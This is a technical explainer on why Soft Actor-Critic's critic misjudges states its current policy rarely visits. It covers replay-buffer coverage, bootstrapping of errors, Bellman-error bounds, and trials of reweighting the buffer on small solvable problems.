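# Why off-policy actor-critic methods such as Soft Actor-Critic misjudge states their current policy rarely visits

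## How Soft Actor-Critic learns values and what calibration means

Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which means that a program uses it to learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers use it mainly where actions are continuous quantities, such as the torques in a robot's joints. SAC trains a *policy* (or *actor*), which gives a probability for each action in each situation, and a *critic*, which estimates how much future reward an action will bring. Both learn from stored experience, most of it collected by earlier versions of the policy. SAC is called *off-policy* because it learns about its current policy from data that other policies collected. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm, which remains one of the most widely used of its kind.

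A common test problem is a simulated humanoid that has to run without falling over. A trained SAC agent does this reliably from its usual starting position, but often fails when it takes control halfway through another agent's run. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) made SAC agents take over from other well-trained SAC agents. The agents taking over fell in 38.0% of the starting states, compared with 0.92% for the agents that had produced those states. Each agent had learned to balance by holding the upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents, so an agent taking over first had to move the body into its own posture.

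The critic may have caused the fall by putting a wrong value on the other agent's posture, which the policy then learned from. Or the critic may have been roughly right, and the policy had no good response because it had little training in such postures. To tell which happened, we need to know what each network learns from.

### States, rewards and discounted value

At each time step the environment is in a *state* $s$. For the humanoid, this is a list of numbers describing how the body is positioned and moving. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ assigns probabilities to the possible *actions* $a$, and the agent samples one. The environment then produces a *reward* $r$ and a next state $s'$.

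The agent aims to collect a large total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), the paper that gave SAC its current form, sets $\gamma = 0.99$. At this setting, a reward's weight halves about every 69 steps, and a steady reward of 5 per step, continued forever, is worth $5/(1-0.99) = 500$.

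The word "soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. SAC adds to each reward the policy's *entropy* $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions, multiplied by a *temperature* $\alpha$. The bonus keeps the policy exploring. With it, the true value of a state under policy $\pi$, and the true value of taking action $a$ there and then following $\pi$, are

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

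*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse et al., 2026) gives the same definitions for a more general family of bonuses. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ includes the entropy bonus only from the next state onward, because the action at $s$ is already fixed.

### The critic's target and the actor's loss

Nobody can look up $Q^\pi$ for a humanoid. SAC has to approximate it with a neural network $Q_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. It stores every step as a *transition* $(s,a,r,s')$ in a *replay buffer* $\mathcal{D}$, draws random batches from the buffer, and for each transition computes a training target:

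$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')\Big], \qquad a' \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot|s').$$

The critic's loss is the average squared distance from that target:

$$J_Q(\theta_i) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights. There are two critics, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and each has a copy, called a *target critic* and marked with a bar. After every update the copy moves 0.5% of the way towards the original, which keeps the target from shifting too fast. *SACn* (2025) counts five networks in all: one policy, two critics and two target critics. (The first version of SAC also had a separate network for $V$, which its developers later found unnecessary.) SAC takes the smaller of the two target values to counter a tendency to overestimate. The term $-\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')$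 is a one-sample estimate of the entropy bonus at $s'$, and it is large when the sampled action was unlikely.

Suppose the reward is 5, the two target critics output 400 and 410, the temperature is 0.2 and $\log\pi_\phi(a'|s')$ is $-3$. The target is then $5 + 0.99\,(400 + 0.6) \approx 401.6$. Only 5 of that comes from the environment, and the rest is the program's own estimate. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate is called *bootstrapping*. If the transition ends the episode, as a fall might, the target is the reward alone.

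The policy learns from a different loss:

$$J_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\;a\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot|s)}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\phi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2}Q_{\theta_i}(s,a)\Big].$$

Lowering this loss moves probability towards actions to which the critic assigns high values, while the first term penalizes concentrating all the probability on one of them. The program computes how small changes in the action affect the critic's output, then shifts the policy towards actions that increase it. Implementations vary slightly. For example, the pseudo-code in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, averages the critics in this step instead of taking their minimum. SAC usually adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep the policy's average entropy near a preset level.

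In the critic's loss, $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ come from the buffer, and only $a'$ comes from the current policy. In the actor's loss, only $s$ comes from the buffer, and the action comes from the current policy. The actor's loss does not include the reward, so the policy learns about reward only through the critic.

Old transitions therefore remain valid. The reward and next state record how the environment responded to an action in a given state, and that response does not depend on which policy chose the action. Kleuker and colleagues argue that SAC is off-policy because the current policy enters the target only at the next state. A target that followed several stored steps in a row would lose this property, since it would include later actions chosen by an older policy.

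Errors can enter the target through the pair $(s',a')$. The state $s'$ did occur, but the current policy chooses the action $a'$, and perhaps no earlier policy tried anything like it there. The target critic still outputs a value for the pair. *Extrapolation error* is error in a learned value at a state or state-action pair that the training data cover thinly or not at all. Through the target, this error passes into the value of $(s,a)$, even though the buffer holds good data for that pair.

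### What the buffer supplies, and for which states

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that trains SAC on a simulated running robot, describes the replay buffer as it is usually set up. The buffer is a sliding window in which new transitions replace the oldest, and each update draws a random batch, typically of 256 transitions. As the policy changes during training, so does its *state distribution*, meaning how often each state occurs. The buffer therefore mixes the distributions of many past policies. States fall into three groups, depending on which policies have visited them.

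The critic gets its most informative training data from states that the current policy visits. Every step adds a new transition with an action chosen by the current policy, so the critic trains on real outcomes of much the same actions that appear in its targets and the actor's loss. If the critic overrates an action, the policy takes it more often, and the worse-than-predicted result goes into the buffer. Acting on a wrong value thus produces the data that correct it, a process called *corrective feedback*.

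*Buffer-only states* are states that earlier policies reached and the buffer still holds, but that the current policy rarely reaches. The actor and critic losses still include them. The critic fits real rewards and next states there, but for actions that older policies took. The actor trains there on newly sampled actions. If these differ from the stored actions, the buffer has no recorded outcomes to check the critic's value estimates against, and it won't gain any while the policy stays away from those states.

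The networks get no training signal in *unseen states*, which neither the current policy nor the buffer covers. They still output a value and an action for such a state, based on what they learned from fitting other states. These outputs may be sensible if the state resembles familiar ones.

The boundaries between these kinds of state are not sharp. In a continuous space no state recurs exactly, so the buffer "covers" a state if it holds a similar one, and how similar it must be depends on how the network generalises. For a humanoid agent, a posture taken from another agent may be a buffer-only state if one of the humanoid's early policies passed through something similar, or an unseen state if none did.

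Updates can sample a buffer-only region very rarely. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* uses a buffer of one million transitions, batches of 256 and one update per environment step. If a region holds 0.1% of the buffer, or 1,000 transitions, an average batch contains $256 \times 0.001 = 0.256$ of them, about one sample every four batches, and roughly 77% of batches contain none. If the policy never returns, this occasional sampling continues until a million newer transitions have replaced the old ones. In a training run of three million steps, the length that Lan and colleagues used, a buffer of that size would end up holding only the last third of the agent's experience. Once its transitions have been evicted, the region counts as unseen. The networks may retain some of what they learned there, but nothing in either loss preserves it as they continue fitting other states.

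A bigger buffer delays a transition's eviction but doesn't increase the total number of times it is expected to be drawn. Once a buffer of $N$ transitions is full, each new transition stays for $N$ steps and is drawn an expected $256/N$ times per step, or 256 times in total whatever $N$ is. Transitions collected while the buffer is still filling are drawn somewhat more often. Raising the *update-to-data ratio*, the number of training updates for each new environment step, multiplies the draws but only repeats the same recorded outcomes.

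In theory, the formula for improving an actor-critic policy weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, with later visits discounted. Vernade and colleagues point out that practical algorithms typically ignore this weighting and train on whatever states the buffer contains. They warn that this mismatch can lead to suboptimal policies, but add that some theoretical and empirical evidence suggests that large enough networks avoid the problem. The mismatch also has a benefit for rarely visited states, because an actor trained only on states its current policy visits would get no practice in states found only in the buffer.

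### Calibration

A critic is *calibrated* at a state when its estimate there agrees with the average discounted return, entropy bonus included, that the current policy actually obtains from that state. The signed gap is

$$\Delta(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

A positive gap is *overestimation* and a negative gap is *underestimation*. The two can cancel when averaged across states, so a critic that is 50 too high in half the states and 50 too low in the other half has an average gap of zero.

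With a simulator, one can estimate the second term by placing the agent in $s$, running the current policy many times, and averaging the discounted sum of rewards and entropy bonuses across runs. The critic's estimate and this average must refer to the same quantity. Benchmark scores are usually plain sums of reward. An agent that earns 5 per step scores 5,000 over 1,000 steps, but its discounted value at the start is about 500, so a perfectly calibrated critic would look ten times too low beside the benchmark score. Evaluations of SAC also often replace the random policy with its mean action, as *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* does, which is strictly a different policy from the one whose value the critic estimates.

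Calibration is not the same as a low training loss. The loss measures *Bellman error*, the disagreement between the critic's estimate and its own target. Leaving aside the minimum and the slow copies, write the Bellman error at a pair as

$$\delta(s,a) = Q_\theta(s,a) - \Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[Q_\theta(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\big]\Big).$$

The true $Q^\pi$ satisfies the same equation with zero on the left. Subtracting one from the other shows that the error in the value at $(s,a)$ equals $\delta(s,a)$ plus $\gamma$ times the expected error at the next pair. Repeating the step gives

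$$Q_\theta(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\delta(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a\Big].$$

So the value error is a discounted sum of the Bellman errors along the policy's future path, and small Bellman errors can add up to a large value error. Suppose a critic is 50 too high everywhere and no episode ends. Its targets are then $0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$ too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.5 at every state-action pair, and a developer watching the loss would see almost nothing wrong.

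The sum also runs over the states and actions that the current policy would meet after $s$, whereas SAC minimises squared Bellman error over the state-action pairs in the buffer. From an unfamiliar posture, the policy may go on to reach pairs that the buffer barely contains, and the average loss gives almost no information about the size of $\delta$ at those pairs.

"Calibration" also commonly refers to statements of uncertainty. A forecaster is calibrated in this sense if it rains on 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A critic calibrated in this sense would output a range of values with a stated probability, and such ranges would contain the policy's true average return that often. Standard SAC does not produce such a range. Its two critics each output a single number, and the difference between them has no stated probability. Because both critics train on the same buffer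 towards the same kind of target, their values can be close together but badly wrong.

### The level of values and the ranking of actions

A policy can act well on wrong values. If the policy could take any shape, the actor's loss at a state would be lowest when

$$\pi(a|s) \propto \exp\big(Q_\theta(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

so the odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values. With $\alpha = 0.2$, an action rated 0.2 above another gets odds of about 2.7 to 1. Adding 100 to both ratings changes nothing. Kleuker and colleagues note that this holds exactly for SAC's policy update: shifting the critic by any amount that depends on the state alone leaves the gradient untouched, sample by sample. The *level* of the values at a state can be off by any amount, and the policy will still learn the right behaviour there if the *ranking* of actions is right. (The sizes of the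 gaps matter as well, since they determine how random the policy remains.)

A critic can also be perfectly calibrated at a state and still rank the actions there wrongly. Suppose two actions are worth 100 and 98, the critic rates them 98 and 100, and the policy chooses each half the time. Then $\Delta(s) = 0$, but the next policy update will favour the worse action. So a fall from a stranger's posture does not prove that the critic misjudged the level there, and a large gap $\Delta(s)$ does not by itself predict a fall.

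However, bootstrapping can turn an error in the level of value estimates into an error in their ranking. Suppose that in some state one action leads to a familiar next state, correctly valued at 100, while another leads to a buffer-only state that is worth 90 but estimated at 110. Both actions earn a reward of 1. Ignoring entropy, their true values are 100 and 90.1, but their targets are 100 and 109.9, so the policy learns to prefer the worse action. The overestimate did not affect the choice of action in the buffer-only state, but it changes the ranking of actions one step earlier. It would have cancelled out only if the estimates for all possible next states had been too high by the same amount.

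One possible way around this is to have the critic learn the differences between actions directly, since these can be small relative to the overall level and hard for a network to resolve. Kleuker and colleagues tried this on fourteen tasks, as part of a comparison that took roughly 27,000 training runs, and found no improvement in return or in robustness to the choice of settings. The test was not clean, because their explicit version dropped SAC's second critic and estimated state values from stored actions, which biased those values towards the policies that had filled the buffer. The learned differences also still depended on estimated levels at the next state, so errors there could affect the ranking in the same way.

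## Theory: what fitting values to a replay buffer guarantees

The critic's loss is an average over the replay buffer. A low average limits the errors at common state-action pairs but still allows large errors at rare ones, and bootstrapping can carry those errors to other states. How large the errors can be depends on how unevenly the buffer covers the states that matter.

### How much error a low average allows

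Consider ordinary regression first, without bootstrapping. Let $x$ be a state-action pair, $\mu(x)$ its share of the buffer, and $e(x)$ the learned function's error there. Let $\nu$ be a test distribution, such as the pairs an agent meets after taking over from a stranger. The average squared error under $\nu$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e^2] = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}\,e(x)^2 \;\le\; C\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2], \qquad C = \max_x \frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

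The largest density ratio $C$ is a simple form of *concentrability coefficient*. Suppose a region holds 0.1% of the buffer's weight and the mean squared error over the whole buffer is 1. If we test only inside that region, keeping its pairs in the same proportions, then $C = 1{,}000$. The mean squared error there can reach 1,000, a root-mean-square error of about 31.6.

A function that is wrong by 31.6 throughout the region and exact everywhere else reaches this limit, yet it has the same loss as a function that is wrong by 1 everywhere. Real critics may stay far below the limit, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that they do. For unseen states, $\mu(x)$ is zero, so $C$ is infinite and there is no limit.

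### How bootstrapping carries an error backwards

In regression, an error in a rare region stays there unless the network generalises it to other inputs. A critic also copies errors backward along recorded transitions. Suppose the buffer holds a sequence of ten transitions, and the current policy would repeat the recorded actions until the last state, where it would take an action that no earlier policy tried. Suppose also that the critic overvalues that action by 20. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the state-action pair one step earlier is $0.99 \times 20 = 19.8$ too high. Once the critic fits that target, the pair before it gets a target about 19.6 too high, and so on. Ten steps back, the error is $20 \times 0.99^{10} \approx 18.1$.

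By the end of this process, the critic fits every recorded transition exactly, so its loss is zero. SAC's slowly updated target networks delay the spread of the error but don't reduce it. If the policy took the untried action only half the time, and the critic valued the alternative correctly, the error passed back would be half as large.

This can happen even when the buffer covers both the old and new policies well. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case, in which both policies start from the same state. The buffer contains the newer policy's actions in the states that policy visits, but may lack them in states that only the older policy visited. The critic still uses its estimates for those missing state-action pairs to update the value of the shared starting state.

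### Bellman error as a proxy for value error

The backward spread explains why a critic can have no measurable Bellman error and still be wrong. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves in general that if the buffer lacks even one state-action pair that the policy can reach from a recorded pair, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly at every recorded pair.

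Even with complete data, Bellman error is a poor measure of a critic's accuracy. The critic that was 50 too high everywhere had a Bellman error of only 0.5. Any constant Bellman error $e$ means a value error of $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $100e$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Fujimoto and colleagues compare a critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere with one that is too high or too low at random. If both are wrong by 1 at every state-action pair, the average absolute Bellman error is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, even though their value errors are the same size. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest value error can be anywhere from about half the largest Bellman error to 100 times it.

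Their experiments show the same gap in trained networks. They trained value functions for fixed expert policies on data from five simulated robots, then checked the estimates against simulated returns. The expert policies came from TD3, a method similar to SAC that learns a deterministic policy. They trained the value functions in two ways. *Bellman residual minimisation* reduces the Bellman error directly by adjusting both the estimate and its target, while *fitted Q-evaluation* adjusts only the estimate and holds the target fixed, as SAC does. To make the data off-policy, they added increasing amounts of noise to the expert's actions.

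The results for the simulated humanoid were as follows. Value errors are fractions of the policy's average true value, so 0.10 means 10%.

| Data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
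| Noise 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With the noisiest data, residual minimisation had a Bellman error several thousand times lower than fitted Q-evaluation, but a value error six times higher. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated values more accurately on every off-policy dataset, although its errors also grew with noise, from 3% to 25% on the simulated cheetah.

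SAC's critic update resembles fitted Q-evaluation, the more accurate method, but Fujimoto and colleagues found that the loss this method minimises tracks value error no better than Bellman error does. Bellman error and value error did correlate strongly when they compared functions trained by the same method and measured both errors on-policy. A falling critic loss is therefore some evidence of lower value error when the data come from the current policy, but much weaker evidence when they come from a mixture of older policies.

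Their account of why fitted Q-evaluation works also indicates when it should fail. Suppose each round fits its targets exactly. The new error at a recorded pair is then $\gamma$ times the old error at the next pair, averaged over where the policy goes. The largest error over the recorded pairs therefore shrinks only if

$$\gamma \max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \big|\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}[\text{error at }(s',a')]\big| \;<\; \max_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}} \big|\text{error at }(s,a)\big|.$$

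At $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest of these next-pair errors can be at most about 1% larger than the largest recorded-pair error. Throughout training, the network therefore has to generalise to untried actions almost as well as it fits recorded ones. It evidently generalised well enough on the noisy datasets, at least on average. But those tests measured accuracy on data from the same noisy policy that supplied the training set, so they didn't measure accuracy in rarely visited states. They also used no entropy bonus and held the policy fixed, whereas a SAC critic has to keep up with a changing policy.

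### Bounds on the value error itself

The density ratio and the accumulation of Bellman errors can be combined into one bound. Let the agent start from some distribution of pairs, and let $d$ be the discounted distribution of the pairs it then meets under the current policy. If $C$ is now the largest ratio of $d$ to $\mu$, and $\delta$ is the Bellman error, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big|Q_\theta - Q^\pi\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d}|\delta| \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\delta^2]}.$$

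If $C = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the root-mean-square Bellman error over the buffer is 1, the bound on the average value error is about 3,160. In a task with a reward of at most 5 per step, no policy has a value above 500 before the entropy bonus, so the bound is too loose to be useful to a developer.

It also requires $C$ to be finite. Fan and Ramadge (2021), in *Explaining Off-Policy Actor-Critic From A Bias-Variance Perspective*, point out that bounded probability ratios rarely hold in practice, and neither does the assumption of a single fixed policy that collected the data. They derive a bound that needs neither. Instead they assume that values and actions are bounded, and that both the learned and the true values change by at most $L$ per unit of change in the action. Moving a distance $w$ away from a recorded action can then add at most $2Lw$ to the error. With high probability,

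$$\text{average value error over the buffer} \;\le\; \text{sampling terms} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\big(\bar\delta + 2L\bar W\big),$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average absolute Bellman error on the buffer. $\bar W$ is the average *Wasserstein distance* between the current policy and the mixture of older ones: how far one would have to move the older policies' probability, on average, to match the current policy's actions. Training the critic reduces only $\bar\delta$. Fan and Ramadge expect the policy mismatch $\bar W$ to grow with the number of episodes until the policy begins to converge.

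This bound is also loose at realistic settings. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, one of the sampling terms alone is about 860, although no value can exceed 100. That term doesn't fall to 100 until there are about 74,000 episodes. The bound also limits only the average error over the buffer's own distribution. Even if that average were 0.1, the values in a region with 0.1% of the weight could be wrong by 100.

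Fan and Ramadge use the bound mainly to compare ways of sampling the buffer. They argue that sampling recent transitions more often reduces the policy mismatch and the sampling error, compared with uniform sampling. This gives old transitions less weight, so it would tend to raise the density ratio in buffer-only states and weaken the loss's guarantee there.

### When repeated updates are stable

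These bounds take a trained critic as given. Whether training settles at all is a separate matter, and for simple critics there is a clean answer. Let the critic be linear, $Q_\theta(s,a) = f(s,a)^\top\theta$, with fixed features $f$ and finitely many states and actions. Suppose policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ filled the buffer. For each one, the diagonal matrix $D_i$ lists how often it visits each pair, with later visits discounted. The matrix $P$ gives the chance of each next state, $\Pi_i$ gives the action probabilities of policy $i$, and $\Pi$ gives those of the current policy. The average critic update then depends on the *key matrix*

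$$K = \sum_{i=1}^n D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi).$$

If $K$ is positive definite, meaning that $u^\top K u > 0$ for every non-zero vector $u$, then small average updates always bring the weights' predictions closer to a single solution. This is because the squared distance between the weights and the solution falls at a rate proportional to $u^\top K u$, where $u$ is the vector of differences between the current predicted values and those at the solution.

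Voelcker and colleagues split the key matrix into two parts:

$$K = \underbrace{\sum_i D_i\,(I - \gamma P\Pi_i)}_{\text{on-policy part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma\sum_i D_i P\,(\Pi_i - \Pi)}_{\text{policy mismatch}}.$$

The on-policy part is positive definite because its weights match its transitions. Under policy $i$, the discounted rate of arrivals at a pair never exceeds the weight of that pair in $D_i$, so whenever the critic bootstraps from a pair, it also trains on that pair with at least as much weight. A short calculation gives

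$$u^\top D_i(I-\gamma P\Pi_i)\,u \;\ge\; (1-\sqrt{\gamma})\sum_x D_i(x)\,u(x)^2.$$

The sum over all policies is strictly positive only if every pair has some weight, a condition that Voelcker and colleagues omit. The mismatch part is zero if every policy in the buffer equals the current one. Otherwise it can be positive or negative, and the on-policy part is not guaranteed to outweigh it.

A single untried action is enough to break the condition. If the current policy would take such an action after a recorded transition, the action's row in $K$ is all zeros but its column is not, so $u^\top K u$ is negative for some $u$. The effect on learning depends on how the critic generalises. In a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each pair, the untried entry keeps its initial value, and learning settles, though possibly on wrong values.

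When state-action pairs share weights, missing data for a single action can make a critic's error grow without limit. Suppose a single weight $\theta$ gives the value $\theta$ to a recorded pair and $2\theta$ to the untried pair that follows it, and that the true value of both is zero. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the recorded pair is $0.99 \times 2\theta = 1.98\theta$. Each update moves $\theta$ towards 1.98 times itself, so any non-zero starting value keeps growing. If the agent tries the missing action equally often, and that action ends the episode with no reward, the combined update to $\theta$ is proportional to $(1.98\theta - \theta) + 2(0 - 2\theta) = -3.02\theta$. The error of the same critic, with the same features, then shrinks towards zero.

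This analysis does not cover SAC. The analysis assumes fixed features, a fixed current policy, and updates without sampling noise, but a deep network changes its features as it learns and SAC changes its policy at every step. Positive definiteness is also sufficient but not necessary, since good features can correctly link untried actions to recorded ones. Voelcker and colleagues therefore claim no theorem for deep critics, though they measured worse fits on the current policy's actions than on recorded ones. Vernade and colleagues note that this kind of update can diverge with nonlinear function approximation. Researchers have proposed critic updates with better guarantees, but few practitioners use them, and SAC and TD3 have no such guarantees.

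Stable learning can still be slow. The theory behind DisCor, a reweighting method covered in the next section, includes problems in which the number of iterations grows exponentially with the length of the task.

### The state weighting in the actor's gradient

So far the mismatch has concerned the critic. The actor's mismatch in state weighting, mentioned earlier, would remain even if the critic were perfect. Let $g(s)$ be the direction in which the policy's weights should move to improve its choice of action at state $s$. For the entropy-regularised return $J$, the exact gradient is

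$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[g(s)\big],$$

where $d^\pi$ is the current policy's discounted state distribution. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction*, write out how SAC replaces $d^\pi$ with the buffer's state distribution, and argue that the resulting bias matters when the two differ a lot.

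The weighting matters only if fitting the policy's parameters to one state worsens its action in another. Suppose the best action is $+1$ in state A and $-1$ in state B, and the loss is the squared distance from the best action. A policy that can choose a separate action in each state learns both best actions under any positive weights. If the policy must take the same action $a$ in both, the loss is lowest at $a = w_A - w_B$, where the weights sum to 1. If the current policy spends 90% of its time in A, weighting by $d^\pi$ gives $a = 0.8$, while a buffer split evenly between the states gives $a = 0$. Averaged over the states the current policy visits, the loss is 0.36 for the first policy and 1 for the second. In the rarely visited state B, the first policy does worse, with a loss of 3.24 compared with 1 for the second.

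Li and colleagues prove that multiplying each state's contribution by the ratio of its density under the current policy to its density in the buffer removes the weighting bias, provided the ratio is known and the buffer covers the policy's states. Errors in the critic remain. In practice, they estimate the ratio with additional networks and accept some bias in the estimate to keep its training stable. They also apply the ratio to the critic's loss. The ratio is close to zero in states that are in the buffer but that the current policy rarely visits, so the correction removes most of the training that the actor and critic would otherwise get there.

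### How much harm the mismatch can do

A bound in Chen (2026), in *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, covers both sources of error in SAC's actor update. The distance between the expected update direction and the exact one, leaving aside the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

$$2G\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\text{buffer states},\, d^\pi) + A\,\epsilon.$$

Here $G$ is the largest size of $g(s)$ at any state, and $A$ limits how fast the action changes with the policy's weights. The *total variation distance* $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the critic's *slope*, meaning how its output changes with the action. An error in the critic's output that is the same for every action doesn't affect the bound.

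If half of the buffer is states the policy never visits, the total variation distance is at least 0.5, and the state-weighting term alone is at least $G$. The exact gradient can be no larger than $G$, so the bound no longer guarantees that the update points in a helpful direction. The slope error also has to be small everywhere, including at rare states, where the buffer provides the least evidence about it.

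Chen also bounds how much an imperfect critic can damage a policy. If the critic's error is at most $\epsilon_Q$ at every state-action pair, and the new policy is at least as good as the old one at every state according to the critic, then the new policy's true value at any state is at most $2\epsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$ below the old one's. The policy can lose up to $2\epsilon_Q$ at each step because the critic's estimate can be $\epsilon_Q$ too high for a bad action and $\epsilon_Q$ too low for a good one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum error of 1 allows the value to fall by up to 200. Because $\epsilon_Q$ is the largest error anywhere, large errors in a single region can make the guarantee useless for all states. SAC also doesn't reliably meet the condition that the new policy be at least as good at every state, since it improves the policy on average over sampled states and not at each one.

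### Convergence despite the mismatch

Under stronger assumptions, an actor trained with the wrong state weighting still reaches the best policy. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2021) proves this for policies stored as lookup tables. An earlier proof by Laroche and Tachet assumed that the algorithm knows the exact values and averages its updates over states. The newer proof covers algorithms that learn the critic and update one sampled state-action pair at a time, and the paper extends the analysis to soft actor-critic methods. In this analysis, the critic learns fastest, the actor learns more slowly, and a penalty that keeps the policy close to uniformly random fades more slowly still.

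The result fits the example with states A and B. When the policy is stored as a table, improving it at one state doesn't change its parameters at any other, so the state weighting affects the speed of learning but not the best action. Large networks can also treat different states more independently, which may explain why Vernade and colleagues report some evidence that they avoid the problem. However, a larger network still learns from the same recorded outcomes.

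The proof also assumes *ergodicity*, meaning that under any policy the algorithm uses to collect data, the agent keeps returning to every state, with long-run frequencies that don't depend on where it started. This ensures that no state permanently disappears from the data. That isn't guaranteed when SAC trains a humanoid, because the policy may stop entering a posture and the buffer eventually discards the old transitions. Even where ergodicity holds, if the agent visits a state once in a million steps, it observes only one new outcome from that state in that time.

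### Why the bounds do not give a direction

All the bounds above use absolute or squared errors, so they are the same for a critic that is 30 too high and one that is 30 too low. The exact formula for value error keeps the sign, but it requires Bellman errors at state-action pairs that the buffer may not contain.

There are also reasons to expect both overestimation and underestimation. The actor moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, which favours overrated actions, and Voelcker and colleagues compare this to an adversarial search for overestimated values. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates lowers the result. This minimum would be too low on average if the critics' errors were independent noise around the true value, but Voelcker and colleagues caution that they may not be.

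Corrective feedback corrects overestimates in regions that the policy can reach. But if the critic undervalues a region, the policy tends to avoid it, so the low estimate can persist. An overestimate can also persist if the policy can no longer reach the region, or if the actions leading there look bad for other reasons.

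## Small solvable problems and trials of reweighting the buffer

Small problems make it easier to check whether a critic's errors correct themselves during training. In a maze of a few hundred squares, unlike on a simulated humanoid, a computer can calculate the true value of every action exactly. Researchers can also give the learner every possible transition, which removes errors due to exploration and random sampling. Any remaining error comes from the network, bootstrapping, or the weight the loss gives each state-action pair.

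In *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) ran such tests on eight small problems. Four were mazes on grids of up to 64 by 64 squares. The others were a chain of states in which one of the two actions sends the agent back to the start, simplified versions of two classic control tasks, and a randomly connected graph of 256 states.

The learner was *Q-learning*, which has no separate policy network. Its target is $r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, so it estimates $Q^*$, the values under the best possible policy, whereas SAC estimates the values of its current policy. In each round of training, the program computed all the targets and then fitted the network to them. Fu and colleagues argue that SAC behaves much like this when its buffer is large, because the buffer's contents then change little between target updates.

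### Which weighting gives the best policy

In the version that supplied every transition, Fu and colleagues varied only the weight of each state-action pair in the loss. The weightings included a uniform one and others based on how often the current policy visited each pair, how often all past policies had visited it (which imitates a replay buffer), or the size of its Bellman error. The uniform, replay and Bellman-error weightings consistently gave the highest returns with both small and large networks. In general, weightings spread more broadly over the pairs produced better policies. How much the weighting changed from one round to the next had little relation to the return.

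The ranking changed when the learner had to collect its own samples. The table gives the average return over five runs, as a fraction of the best policy's return, for networks with two layers of 16 or 64 units.

| Weighting | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Uniform | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Visits of the current policy | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Visits of the best policy | 0.30 | 0.21 |
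| Prioritised experience replay | 0.42 | 0.49 |

*Prioritised experience replay* (PER) is an older method that draws transitions with large Bellman errors more often. Weighting by the current policy's visits now gave about twice the return of uniform weighting with the smaller network, and more than 1.5 times the return with the larger one. Broad coverage is best when every value in the loss is exact, but a learner with few samples does better by concentrating on states its policy reaches.

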